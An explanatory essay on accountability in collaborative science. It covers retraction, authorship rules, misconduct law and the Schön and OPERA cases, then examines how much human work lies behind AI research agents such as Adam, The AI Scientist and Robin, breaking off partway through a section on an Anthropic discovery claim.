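Division of labour within a team can remove checks as well as add them. In *Pathogenic organization in science*, Walsh, Lee and Tang (2019) compared 195 retracted papers with 349 matched, unretracted papers. They measured each team's division of labour by the share of tasks that only one member carried out. Papers from teams with a higher share were more likely to have been retracted, even after they controlled for team size. High-stakes incentives and institutional corruption were also associated with retraction.

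In an article about the research, Lee and Walsh explain how this could happen without anyone cheating. One person may prepare the samples, another run the test and a third do the statistics, each with a different idea of what the others need. Doubts may not get passed on. In the bacterium study, the person at the bench may know that the plate reader behaved oddly on Tuesday, while the analyst receives only the numbers. Each member may also assume that someone else has checked the results.

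Colleagues who trust each other may be reluctant to ask awkward questions, and a dishonest person can exploit this. An investigation found that the accounting professor James Hunton was the only source of the data in the studies it examined. He gave his co-authors summaries and told them confidentiality agreements prevented him from naming the firms. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated results at Bell Laboratories, had co-authors in a similar position.

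Walsh and colleagues found an association, but part of the causation may run the other way, since someone inventing data has a good reason to keep that task to himself. Retractions are also an imperfect measure of error, because journals retract only papers whose faults somebody has noticed and pursued. And because the researchers matched other papers to retracted ones, their figures do not show how often highly specialised teams produce papers that journals later retract.

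The finding also doesn't favour giving all the work to one person. Someone who works alone would get the highest possible score on this measure, because exactly one person does every task. The danger seems to be that nobody else knows how a task went. An AI research agent that runs a whole study avoids misunderstandings between colleagues, but then no colleague has worked on any part of the study.

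### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA was an experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that detected neutrinos in a beam from CERN, about 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. In September 2011 the collaboration, which had more than 150 members, reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The estimated uncertainty was about ten nanoseconds, so chance was an unlikely explanation. If the measurement was right, the neutrinos had travelled faster than special relativity allows.

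The group had been careful. It had collected about 16,000 neutrino events over three years and asked outside measurement experts to calibrate the clocks. It had also analyzed the data blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing corrections until the end. Even so, some members wanted more checks and declined to sign the first paper.

In November the group repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles, which ruled out a mistake in how it had matched neutrinos to the original long pulses. The result was almost the same, 62 nanoseconds, but the new measurement relied on the same connection to the clock.

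Members of OPERA found the fault by checking the timing equipment piece by piece. The optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to the experiment's main clock had a loose connector, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock therefore ran behind, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. A smaller fault in the clock's oscillator had partly offset this error. OPERA announced both problems in February 2012.

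Other experiments in the same underground laboratory helped settle the matter. Some cosmic-ray particles had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD. Their timing showed that OPERA's clock had been wrong by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 to 2011. In March 2012 another experiment, ICARUS, reported that neutrinos from the same beam had travelled at the speed of light, within its measurement uncertainty. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator resigned at the end of that month.

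Physicists had doubted the result from the start, partly because neutrinos from an exploding star in a nearby galaxy had reached Earth only a few hours before the star's light in 1987. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much lower energies than the neutrinos from CERN.

OPERA's size gave it little protection against the clock error, because most of its members had to accept the clock's reading. Blind analysis could not correct the error either.

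### Which divisions catch errors

ICARUS was a useful check because it had its own detector and fibre for the time signal, so OPERA's loose connector could not affect it. Its members did not need OPERA to be right, and they knew how to time neutrinos. The check would have been weaker if any of these conditions had been missing. If ICARUS had used OPERA's clock, it would probably have confirmed the error. Co-authors who want the same paper to succeed have less reason to look for a fault, even if they have the skill to find it. A sceptical outsider from another field may be unable to tell a good calibration from a bad one.

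It is hard to find someone who is both competent to check a piece of work and independent of the people who did it. Checkers usually need to have learned similar methods, and that training also leads them to share assumptions. Competing experiments partly solve this problem, because people with the same training use different equipment and have different reputations at stake. Dividing a single study into separate tasks gives much less protection, particularly if one person controls the data and everyone else sees only a summary.

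For work within a team, Lee and Walsh recommend independent checks, rotating tasks, training members in each other's jobs and making tasks overlap where one person hands over to the next. They accept that these measures may make a team less productive. In the bacterium study, the analyst might spend a few mornings at the plate reader. She would learn what a contaminated well looks like, and might notice the problem with the compound's colour. But if she also helped to choose the hypothesis and needed the paper to get a job, she might be slow to doubt the experiment even if she understood it well.

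## How named people are made to answer for results

Some errors get past every check and into print. When a reader finds one, somebody has to explain the result and correct it, and anyone seriously at fault may face a penalty. Journals, universities and funders handle this through authorship rules, statements of who did what, retraction and the law on research misconduct. These work best when a few people know how a study was done. Large collaborations made them harder to apply well before AI research agents existed.

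### What authors agree to

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors, publishes the definition of an author that most medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

1. She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
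2. She drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A person who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or edited the text gets an acknowledgement instead of authorship. Anyone who meets the first criterion must have the chance to meet the second and third, so a professor cannot exclude a student by never showing her the draft.

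The fourth criterion, which ICMJE added in 2013, makes every author responsible for seeing that questions about any part of the work are properly answered, including parts that author does not understand. If a reader of the bacterium paper asks why the team discarded six wells, the statistician may not know what a contaminated well looks like, but she has to find the co-author who does and make sure the reader's question is resolved. ICMJE also expects her to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in their integrity. It excludes AI chatbots from authorship because they cannot take on this responsibility.

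The corresponding author deals with the journal and should remain available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data. ICMJE cannot punish an author who fails to respond, so any penalty has to come from a journal, an employer or a funder. ICMJE also tells editors to leave disputes about who deserves to be an author to the institution where the work took place.

Authorship also serves other purposes, which can conflict with accountability. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five, including allocating credit and helping readers to judge credibility. BSPS's *Against Authorship* gives the example of a researcher who contributes an important analysis but disagrees with the paper's conclusion. The ICMJE criteria require authors to approve the final version, so she must either vouch for a conclusion she does not believe or lose the credit for her work.

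Kiermer, Bibbins-Domingo and Skipper (2026), in *A responsible authorship culture is needed and it is a collective responsibility*, write that the tradition of rewarding only intellectual contributions often keeps people who do critical work off the author list. They point to the growing importance of those who look after data and code. When these people are left off, the person best able to answer a reader's question about the data may never have been asked to take responsibility for the results.

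### Contributors and guarantors

In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and his colleagues Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors. Each paper would state what every contributor had done, so that readers could see whom to credit and whom to question. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had contributed substantially and made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project. Guarantors would answer publicly for that project.

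Rennie objected to making every author answer for everything. Researchers look for collaborators because they lack certain skills, so he thought it "delusional and dangerous" to expect them to answer for work that requires those skills. A doctor who collects tumour samples for a study, for instance, cannot vouch for the molecular biology or the statistics. *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, which quotes Rennie, adds that joint accountability discourages collaboration and is unfair to people who had no part in the misconduct.

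Some journals, including the *BMJ*, ask for a guarantor, who takes responsibility for the whole paper. But *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* asks whether anyone can be fully responsible when nobody took an active part in all of the work. To repeat every step, a guarantor would need all her colleagues' skills and a lot of time. If she only asks them whether their work is sound, she relies on their honesty as much as any other author does. A more practical check is to sample the raw data, ask to see how a figure was made and find out who else has checked it.

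Lists of contributions have spread further than guarantors. Many publishers now use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which has 14 roles. They fit the stages of a study roughly as follows:

| Part of the work | CRediT roles |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and design | Conceptualization; methodology |
| Experiments | Investigation; resources |
| Analysis | Data curation; formal analysis; software; validation |
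| Communication | Visualization; writing the original draft; reviewing and editing |
| Running the project | Funding acquisition; project administration; supervision |

People can have more than one role and can share roles. The philosopher Robert Pennock proposed a similar system in 1996, modeled on film credits. In American Scientist (2024), he argues that such lists help to assign blame as well as credit. If someone made up the growth readings, the list shows who ran the experiment and who only drew the graphs.

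Pennock also compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque, because the signer confirms that she has checked the work and will stand by it. None of the 14 CRediT roles commits anyone to vouching for the whole paper. Even "validation", which means checking that results can be reproduced, describes a task someone has carried out. A journal that wants someone to vouch for the whole paper has to ask for that separately.

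### Correcting and retracting a paper

Anyone can tell a journal that a paper is wrong. The editor normally asks the authors to respond. If the answer is unconvincing and the problem may involve misconduct, the editor can ask the authors' university to investigate, since a journal has no power to take away notebooks or question staff. The editor then decides what to publish.

Journals publish a correction when an error does not invalidate a paper's main findings. They publish an expression of concern to warn readers of unresolved doubts, for example while a university is investigating. They retract a paper to tell readers not to rely on it, though it usually stays online with a notice attached. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of editors and publishers, advises editors to retract when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct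 or an honest mistake.

Authors can request a retraction, as Arnold and her colleagues did, but they cannot veto one. *Science* retracted the arsenic paper against its authors' wishes. Universities and government agencies can recommend retraction, but they also have to persuade the journal.

Retraction requires much less proof of fault than a punishment would. It also affects every co-author, including those who did their own part well. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues found that a retraction reduced citations to the authors' earlier papers, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. So scientists seem to lose less by reporting a mistake than by waiting for someone else to find it, which gives them a reason to report it promptly.

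### The law on research misconduct

A US regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, covers misconduct in biomedical and behavioural research that has public health funding, including money from the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the regulation in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which applies to allegations that institutions have received since 1 January 2026.

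Research misconduct takes three forms: fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A researcher can commit them when planning or carrying out a study, publishing its results, or judging other people's work. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them, such as writing down readings for a plate that nobody ran. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. An example is deleting the data from wells with fast growth to make a compound look effective. Plagiarism is using another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. Disputes among collaborators over authorship don't count as plagiarism.

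A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community. Someone who measures ten outcomes and reports only the one that worked has left out results, which might fit the definition of falsification. But the more common this is in a field, the harder it is to show that one person departed from accepted practice.

To be found responsible for research misconduct, a person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Under HHS's definitions, people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they go ahead with "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If a student warns her professor that a colleague is inventing readings, and he submits the paper without looking into it, he may be reckless even though he invented nothing. If nobody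 had warned him and he had never looked at the readings, he would have been careless, but it would be hard to show that he knew of a risk.

Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after several commenters said it did not make the regulation clearer. If the analyst pasted two columns in the wrong order by mistake, her paper needs correcting, but she has not committed misconduct. The institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, and must consider any credible evidence of honest error.

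It is evidence of misconduct if an accused researcher deliberately destroys records after learning of the allegations, or claims to have records but refuses to hand them over.

The researcher's own institution does most of the investigating:

| Stage | What the institution decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Whether the allegation falls under the regulation and is credible and specific enough to pursue | No fixed limit, but it must act promptly |
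| Inquiry | Whether the evidence justifies an investigation | 90 days, or longer if circumstances require |
| Investigation | Whether misconduct occurred and who committed it | 180 days, unless the government grants an extension |

The institution must secure the research records, where possible before or when it notifies the accused. During an investigation, it must interview the accused, the complainant and other available people with relevant information. Its investigators must not have unresolved conflicts of interest. If they recommend a finding of misconduct, their report must name the individuals responsible, classify the misconduct and identify any papers that need correction or retraction. The institution must also take reasonable steps to protect good-faith complainants from retaliation.

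The Office of Research Integrity, part of HHS, then reviews the case and can make its own finding. HHS may reprimand the researcher, require supervision of her future grants, bar her from advisory roles or try to recover the grant money. It can separately bar her from federal funding for a period, and her employer can dismiss her. She can appeal HHS's decisions to an administrative law judge.

The regulation covers only misconduct from the six years before the allegation, with some exceptions. Institutions also have a conflict of interest, because a university that finds misconduct may lose a successful researcher and damage its reputation. Federal review reduces this problem but does not remove it, because it starts from the records the university has collected.

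### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent, in the late 1990s. He and his colleagues reported making organic materials act as superconductors and lasers, and building transistors from single molecules. These results excited physicists for more than two years, but other laboratories could not reproduce them. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), Bell Labs managers learned of some problems in autumn 2001 and blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

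The following spring, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike. In *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, Durrani (2002) reports that the first similarities involved two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In May, Bell Labs asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to lead a committee of five. One other member worked at Bell Labs and another at a company Lucent had spun off, so the committee was not wholly independent. It examined 24 allegations about 25 papers, which Schön had written with 20 co-authors in various combinations.

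Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, found that Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone. Others had supplied starting materials, but no co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results. Schön had not kept proper laboratory records and had deleted nearly all his raw data, reportedly because his computer had too little memory. None of the devices still worked. The machine he had used to apply a crucial insulating layer, at his former university in Konstanz, Germany, no longer produced films of the quality he had reported.

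The committee therefore turned to early electronic drafts of the papers, which still contained the numbers behind some of the graphs. One graph showed how the electrical resistance of polythiophene, a plastic, changed with temperature at several densities of electric charge. When the investigators divided one curve by 3.96, it matched another at every point but one. Two separate measurements would not agree that closely. A manuscript on the insulating layer reported such precise statistics that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to obtain them. In a third case, he admitted replacing part of a measured curve with a formula because he felt "a smoother curve would look much better."

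The committee concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. It found six others troubling but without compelling evidence of misconduct, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Schön said that some of the duplicated data could have been honest mistakes. The committee answered that so many mistakes suggested a deeper problem and showed, at a minimum, reckless disregard for data. Bell Labs fired him in September 2002. He still said that he had observed the effects, but the committee could not determine whether any of them were real because it had no data, devices or witnesses to check them against.

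Beasley's committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It then asked whether they had taken enough care over papers that carried their names, and found that physicists had no widely accepted standard for this. The committee drew up its own working principles, under which it considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work, and rejected the view that each co-author is responsible for the entire paper. It found that most of the co-authors had met their responsibilities under these principles, but said it was not qualified to settle one case.

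Physics Today reports that the committee focused on Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author. He had acted appropriately once people raised explicit concerns, but the committee wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional checks for such extraordinary results. Batlogg said he had asked for more data and experimental details at the time, and that in retrospect this was not enough. Some physicists could not understand why he had never gone to Konstanz to watch Schön work. Another co-author, Christian Kloc, grew pure crystals for groups around the world and pointed out that he could not be present for every measurement.

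The committee was right to separate misconduct from a lack of care, but it is uncomfortable that Schön's co-authors shared the credit for his apparent breakthroughs and none of them had to answer formally for failing to look at the raw data. The ICMJE's later requirement that authors agree to have questions investigated might not have changed much, because Batlogg did respond once he heard specific concerns. He would have needed a duty to check the data before anyone complained.

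Bell Labs left it to the co-authors to retract the papers, and journals had retracted more than twenty by the spring of 2003. The University of Konstanz took away Schön's doctorate in 2004, although it had found no fraud in his thesis, and a German federal court upheld the decision in 2013. Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and to show manuscripts to colleagues before publication. In November 2002 the American Physical Society revised its guidelines so that all co-authors share some responsibility for a paper. Under these rules, those who lead the work or are accountable for its critical data are responsible for the whole paper, while people with a limited role are responsible mainly for their own part.

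### When nobody can answer for the whole

Bertram Batlogg could have travelled to Konstanz to check the work of his co-author Jan Hendrik Schön, but in a collaboration of several hundred people, nobody can check everyone else's work. Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argue in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014) that such collaborations create a crisis of accountability, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

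Their argument starts from the choices researchers make throughout a study. Many of these choices require balancing two errors, such as raising a false alarm and missing a real danger, and the balance depends partly on which error the researcher thinks is worse. In a large collaboration, people with different training and interests make these choices separately, and the choices become hard to trace once the results are combined. Nobody then knows what standard of evidence the final claim has met, so nobody can fully answer for it.

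Suppose two hospitals each give a new drug to 100 patients, and in each hospital 12 patients get mild headaches and three get severe ones. Doctors at one hospital record every headache as a side effect because they worry most about missing harm. Doctors at the other record only the severe ones because they worry about scaring people away from a useful drug. The first hospital reports 15 cases and the second reports three, so a paper that combines them gives a rate of 9%. The true rate is 15% for any headache and 3% for severe ones, so 9% is wrong for both. Every doctor can defend her own records, but the statistician who calculated the 9% may not know that the hospitals counted differently.

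Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that in much collaborative medical research no one understands both the paper's overall contribution and how each component supports it. Some scientific models have also developed over so many years that nobody can now work out why they have their present form. Levy concludes that either authorship cannot require accountability for a whole paper, or science has far fewer authors than people think.

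Large collaborations have ways of dealing with this. A well-run clinical trial defines side effects in a written protocol before the first patient enrols, and its monitors compare the hospitals' records. Some trials send doubtful cases to a central committee that does not know which treatment each patient received. In the example, the committee would apply one definition of a headache to all 200 patients. At ATLAS, colleagues review each paper internally, and newcomers have to do about a year of technical work for the collaboration before they can sign one.

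*When Authorship Isn't Enough*, which draws on interviews with high-energy physicists, observes that large collaborations increasingly resemble organisations. Like companies, they can therefore make some people answerable because of their posts. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator resigned after the neutrino error, although the loose connector was not evidence of misconduct by either.

Holding the whole group responsible is harder. *Authorship and Citizen Science* describes a hypothetical paper with 2,000 birdwatchers as a collective co-author, some of whom have deliberately misreported what they saw. A journal that banned the whole group would mostly punish honest members, but it might be unable to tell which members had lied. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can be responsible in its own right. Palermos (2022) notes in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*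 that several deny it and conclude that research groups are not agents over and above their members.

A more modest approach divides the duty. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, a set of recommendations from 2026, would hold all authors accountable for their own contributions. It would also require at least some of them to ensure that someone investigates and resolves questions about any part of the work, including parts they didn't work on. Levy considers a similar reading of the ICMJE's fourth criterion and finds it too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could meet it.

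His objection is good if the aim is to decide who deserves to be an author. It matters less to a reader who has found a possible error and needs someone with a duty to have it investigated. OPERA's members traced their timing error without any of them needing to understand the whole experiment.

The arrangement fails if nobody can reconstruct what happened in one part of the work. Winsberg and his colleagues are most convincing about such cases, including that of an old model whose builders left no record of their choices. They recommend describing the collaboration as well as its methods, including who made which judgements and how their interests may have affected those judgements. The statistician would have learned from such a description that the two hospitals counted headaches differently, and Schön's co-authors would have learned how much of their work depended on measurements that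 only he had seen.

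## What one system does when it performs every stage

AI research agents are designed to work almost entirely alone, as Jan Hendrik Schön did, but people still do part of the work. Calling the agents "autonomous" makes it easy to overlook how much people do.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a robot scientist called Adam, which they described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biochemists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes code for the enzymes responsible. Adam had a model of yeast metabolism written in formal logic. To find candidates, Adam looked for genes that code for similar enzymes in other organisms, then proposed the yeast genes that most resembled them.

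To test a hypothesis, Adam grew yeast that lacked the suspected gene, with and without added nutrients, and measured how quickly the cultures became cloudy. King explains that Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, then revised the probability of each. Suppose genes A and B are equally likely to be the right one, and yeast without A is nine times as likely to grow slowly if A is right as if B is. Slow growth would then raise A's probability from 50% to 90%.

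People chose the problem, supplied the model, restocked the robot, repeated key experiments by hand and wrote the paper. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next tests.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

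Adam could study only the kind of problem its designers had prepared it for. Newer agents use language models, which can write code and prose on almost any subject. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and university researchers in Canada and Britain built one called The AI Scientist. It does machine learning research, so its experiments run entirely on computers.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions. One starts from working code that people supply. The other writes its own code from scratch, and goes through these steps:

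| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A research area or theme | Hypotheses with plans for testing them | The system ranks ideas; people chose among them in the main test |
| Literature check | Each idea | Ideas that do not closely resemble earlier work | The system, after searching an online index of papers |
| Code | A plan, plus any error messages from earlier attempts | A program | The system marks programs that crash as faulty |
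| Experiment | A working program and data | Measurements, graphs and notes | Language models pick the most promising version |
| Manuscript | Results, notes and graphs | A formatted paper | The system revises it; people chose among finished papers in the main test |
| Automated review | The finished paper | Scores, criticisms and a decision | A language model that combines five reviews |

One of The AI Scientist's projects concerned shortcuts in learning. A program that learns to recognise handwritten digits may rely on colour instead of shape if, for example, most of the sevens it sees are red. The AI Scientist proposed slowing down the parts of the program that learn fastest. It built a set of coloured digits to test the idea, adjusted how strongly to slow the learning, and added photographs of birds. Finally, it changed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

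The system builds a tree of different versions of the experiment and runs several at once, for up to an hour each. It may repair a version that crashes or try to improve one that works. At the end of each phase, the version that a language model judges best becomes the starting point for the next. The last two phases end when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the answer is clear.

Picking the best-scoring version favours lucky runs. The system can repeat an experiment with different random starting values and report the average and spread, which helps expose this kind of luck. But a reader cannot tell from the average how many other versions the system tried and dropped.

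To write the paper, the system fills in a standard conference template and searches the literature again for work to cite. A model that can interpret images checks whether the captions match the graphs. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, runs alongside the main programme and looks for interesting negative results. The organisers and a university ethics board had approved the experiment. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones.

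One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked. The other two manuscripts scored below the threshold. The team withdrew its submissions after the review, as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such papers.

The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper. However, Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers did not hold the usual final review, at which they could still have rejected it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana AI's own researchers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

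Sakana AI wrote that people "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers. The technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), describes more human selection. The system first produced about 20 ideas. The team then changed its instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. People chose three of these ideas, had the system run each one several times, and picked the best manuscript for each.

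Lu and colleagues chose which papers to submit by looking for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the paper claimed, and correct formatting. According to their contribution statement, three of the human authors read many AI-generated papers to make this choice and checked the code.

Nobody edited the chosen manuscripts. The team argues that without any filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater cost. This fairly defends the claim that a machine wrote the paper, but it does not show how often the machine writes a good one. Suppose one manuscript in 20 is good enough for the workshop. If the manuscripts are independent, the chance that a batch of 30 contains at least one good enough for a careful reader to pick out is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The team acknowledges in the technical report that it wanted to know whether at least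 one paper could pass, not what fraction would.

Around the same time, the start-up Autoscience announced that papers by its system, Carl, had passed review for ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Sakana AI describes another group's entry to that track, apparently Carl's. People wrote the related work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track is meant to be inclusive, and the papers were accepted.

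### The automated reviewer

The AI Scientist's last step is to review its own paper. Its automated reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. It writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers that people had submitted to ICLR, and counted its decision as correct when it matched the conference's. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score about 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. Its language model's training data might have included those decisions, so they also tested it on papers from 2025, where it scored 66%.

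For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Judged against each other, the committees also had a balanced accuracy of 66%. The comparison is not exact because the two conferences received different papers.

The similar totals hide opposite kinds of error:

| | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | Human committees |
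|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 17% | 17% | 52% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 45% | 52% | 17% |

The automated reviewer is much more lenient than a human committee. Suppose 100 manuscripts arrive and ten deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 55, including eight of the good ones. A human committee would accept about 20, including five good ones. The automated reviewer finds more of the good papers but lets through about three times as many bad ones, a serious weakness when it is screening the output of a system that can write papers cheaply.

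Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Papers scored higher when the system used newer language models or ran more experiments. The trend is encouraging for the developers, but its reliability depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

An AI agent that studies diseases needs a person to do the lab work on cells. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two such agents, Robin from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse and Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind.

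*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the FutureHouse paper, describes who did what. People gave the Robin system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. A language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Robin chose to focus on helping cells at the back of the eye engulf debris, reviewed about 400 papers on the subject, and suggested 30 existing drugs to test.

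The researchers took the top five candidates from Robin's ranking. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. They did the laboratory work, uploaded the data and told Robin what type of analysis to run. Robin analysed the results, recommended a follow-up experiment and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, had the largest effect.

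In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the engulfing of beads 7.5-fold, compared with 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both results favour the drug, but the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial. Analysts of such data have to decide which signals come from healthy single cells. Robin's choices about this can vary between runs, so it can analyse the same data ten times and look for a consensus.

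FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), credits the system with combining hypothesis generation, experimental strategy, data analysis and ideas for follow-up work. The list does not include carrying out the experiments.

Co-Scientist focuses on the first stage of research. It uses several agents to generate, debate and rank hypotheses, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on a different research system, classes it as a hypothesis generator. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Co-Scientist proposed treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, that showed promise in tests on cell lines. It also suggested new drug targets for liver fibrosis and identified genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance. The developers of both systems say the systems are designed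 to work with scientists and that a scientist would always be involved.

### Three studies with human participants

Explore Science, an Australian company, automated more of the experiment by studying people online. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports three psychology studies of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Some of its authors work for the company.

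The system has more than 50 agents, with a master agent that coordinates the rest. It formed hypotheses, calculated how many participants it needed and recorded its predictions before it had any data. It then wrote the code to set up recruitment, analysed the results and wrote three manuscripts. An average study took about 17 hours, not counting data collection, and cost about $114 to run. The participants cost about another $4,500.

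The researchers supplied the two tasks and the questionnaire, already built into an online experiment. They obtained ethics approval, checked the settings and launched the study by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants. Afterwards, people chose between versions of some figures and adjusted the tables.

Only the first study collected data, from 288 people, 277 of whom provided usable results. The other two analysed the same data. The third study's sample size calculation gave a target of 566 participants, about twice as many as it had, so its estimates are less precise.

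Wehr and colleagues also tested whether the system's internal checks were useful. They removed the agent that reviews the methods and ran one study three times without it. They did the same for the agents that review the analysis and the writing. In each case, one of the three runs failed completely. This suggests the reviewing agents help, though three runs are too few to show how much.

They also repeated one study five times from the same research question and data. The analyses differed considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. This is evidence of consistency, but five runs of one system could also share the same oversight.

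### What "autonomous" leaves out

The following table lists what people did at each stage. A dash means that the system did the stage without them.

| System | Question and hypothesis | Experiment | Analysis | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Chose the problem; supplied a model of yeast | Restocked the robot; repeated key tests | — | Wrote the paper |
| The AI Scientist | Set the theme; chose three of about 40 ideas | — | Checked the code | Chose which manuscripts to submit |
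| Robin | Chose the disease; chose how many drugs to test | Did the laboratory work | Wrote instructions; did their own analysis for comparison | Wrote the paper |
| Co-Scientist | Set the research goal | Did the laboratory work | Interpreted results with the system | Wrote the paper |
| Explore Science's system | Supplied the tasks and questionnaire | Obtained ethics approval; launched and monitored the study | Inspected and reran the code | Chose figures; adjusted tables |

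Within a single run, The AI Scientist works at the highest degree of autonomy. The workshop test as a whole was less autonomous because people chose among the system's ideas and then among its finished papers. This selection also served as quality control, so the workshop's reviewers did not see a random sample of the system's work.

Whoever chooses the question also influences what counts as success. The AI Scientist's best paper described a method that failed, and the team had chosen a workshop for such papers. Sakana AI defends this choice by arguing that science needs more places to publish negative results. That is true, but the same manuscript might have done worse at a workshop for methods that work.

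Laboratory work involves judgement as well as labour. Robin's researchers switched to beads for a practical reason, but the switch also changed what the experiment measured. A drug that helps cells engulf beads may not help them as much with the debris they have to clear in the eye.

Agents also depend on people's earlier work. In its first round of tests, Robin had success with a compound called Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's suggestion of the compound to a single paper from its literature search that had already shown the compound helped similar cells engulf material. Readers can find a published paper and credit its authors, but it is much harder to establish what an agent drew from unpublished work.

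### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had led the discovery of an unusual molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling.

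One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a microbial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

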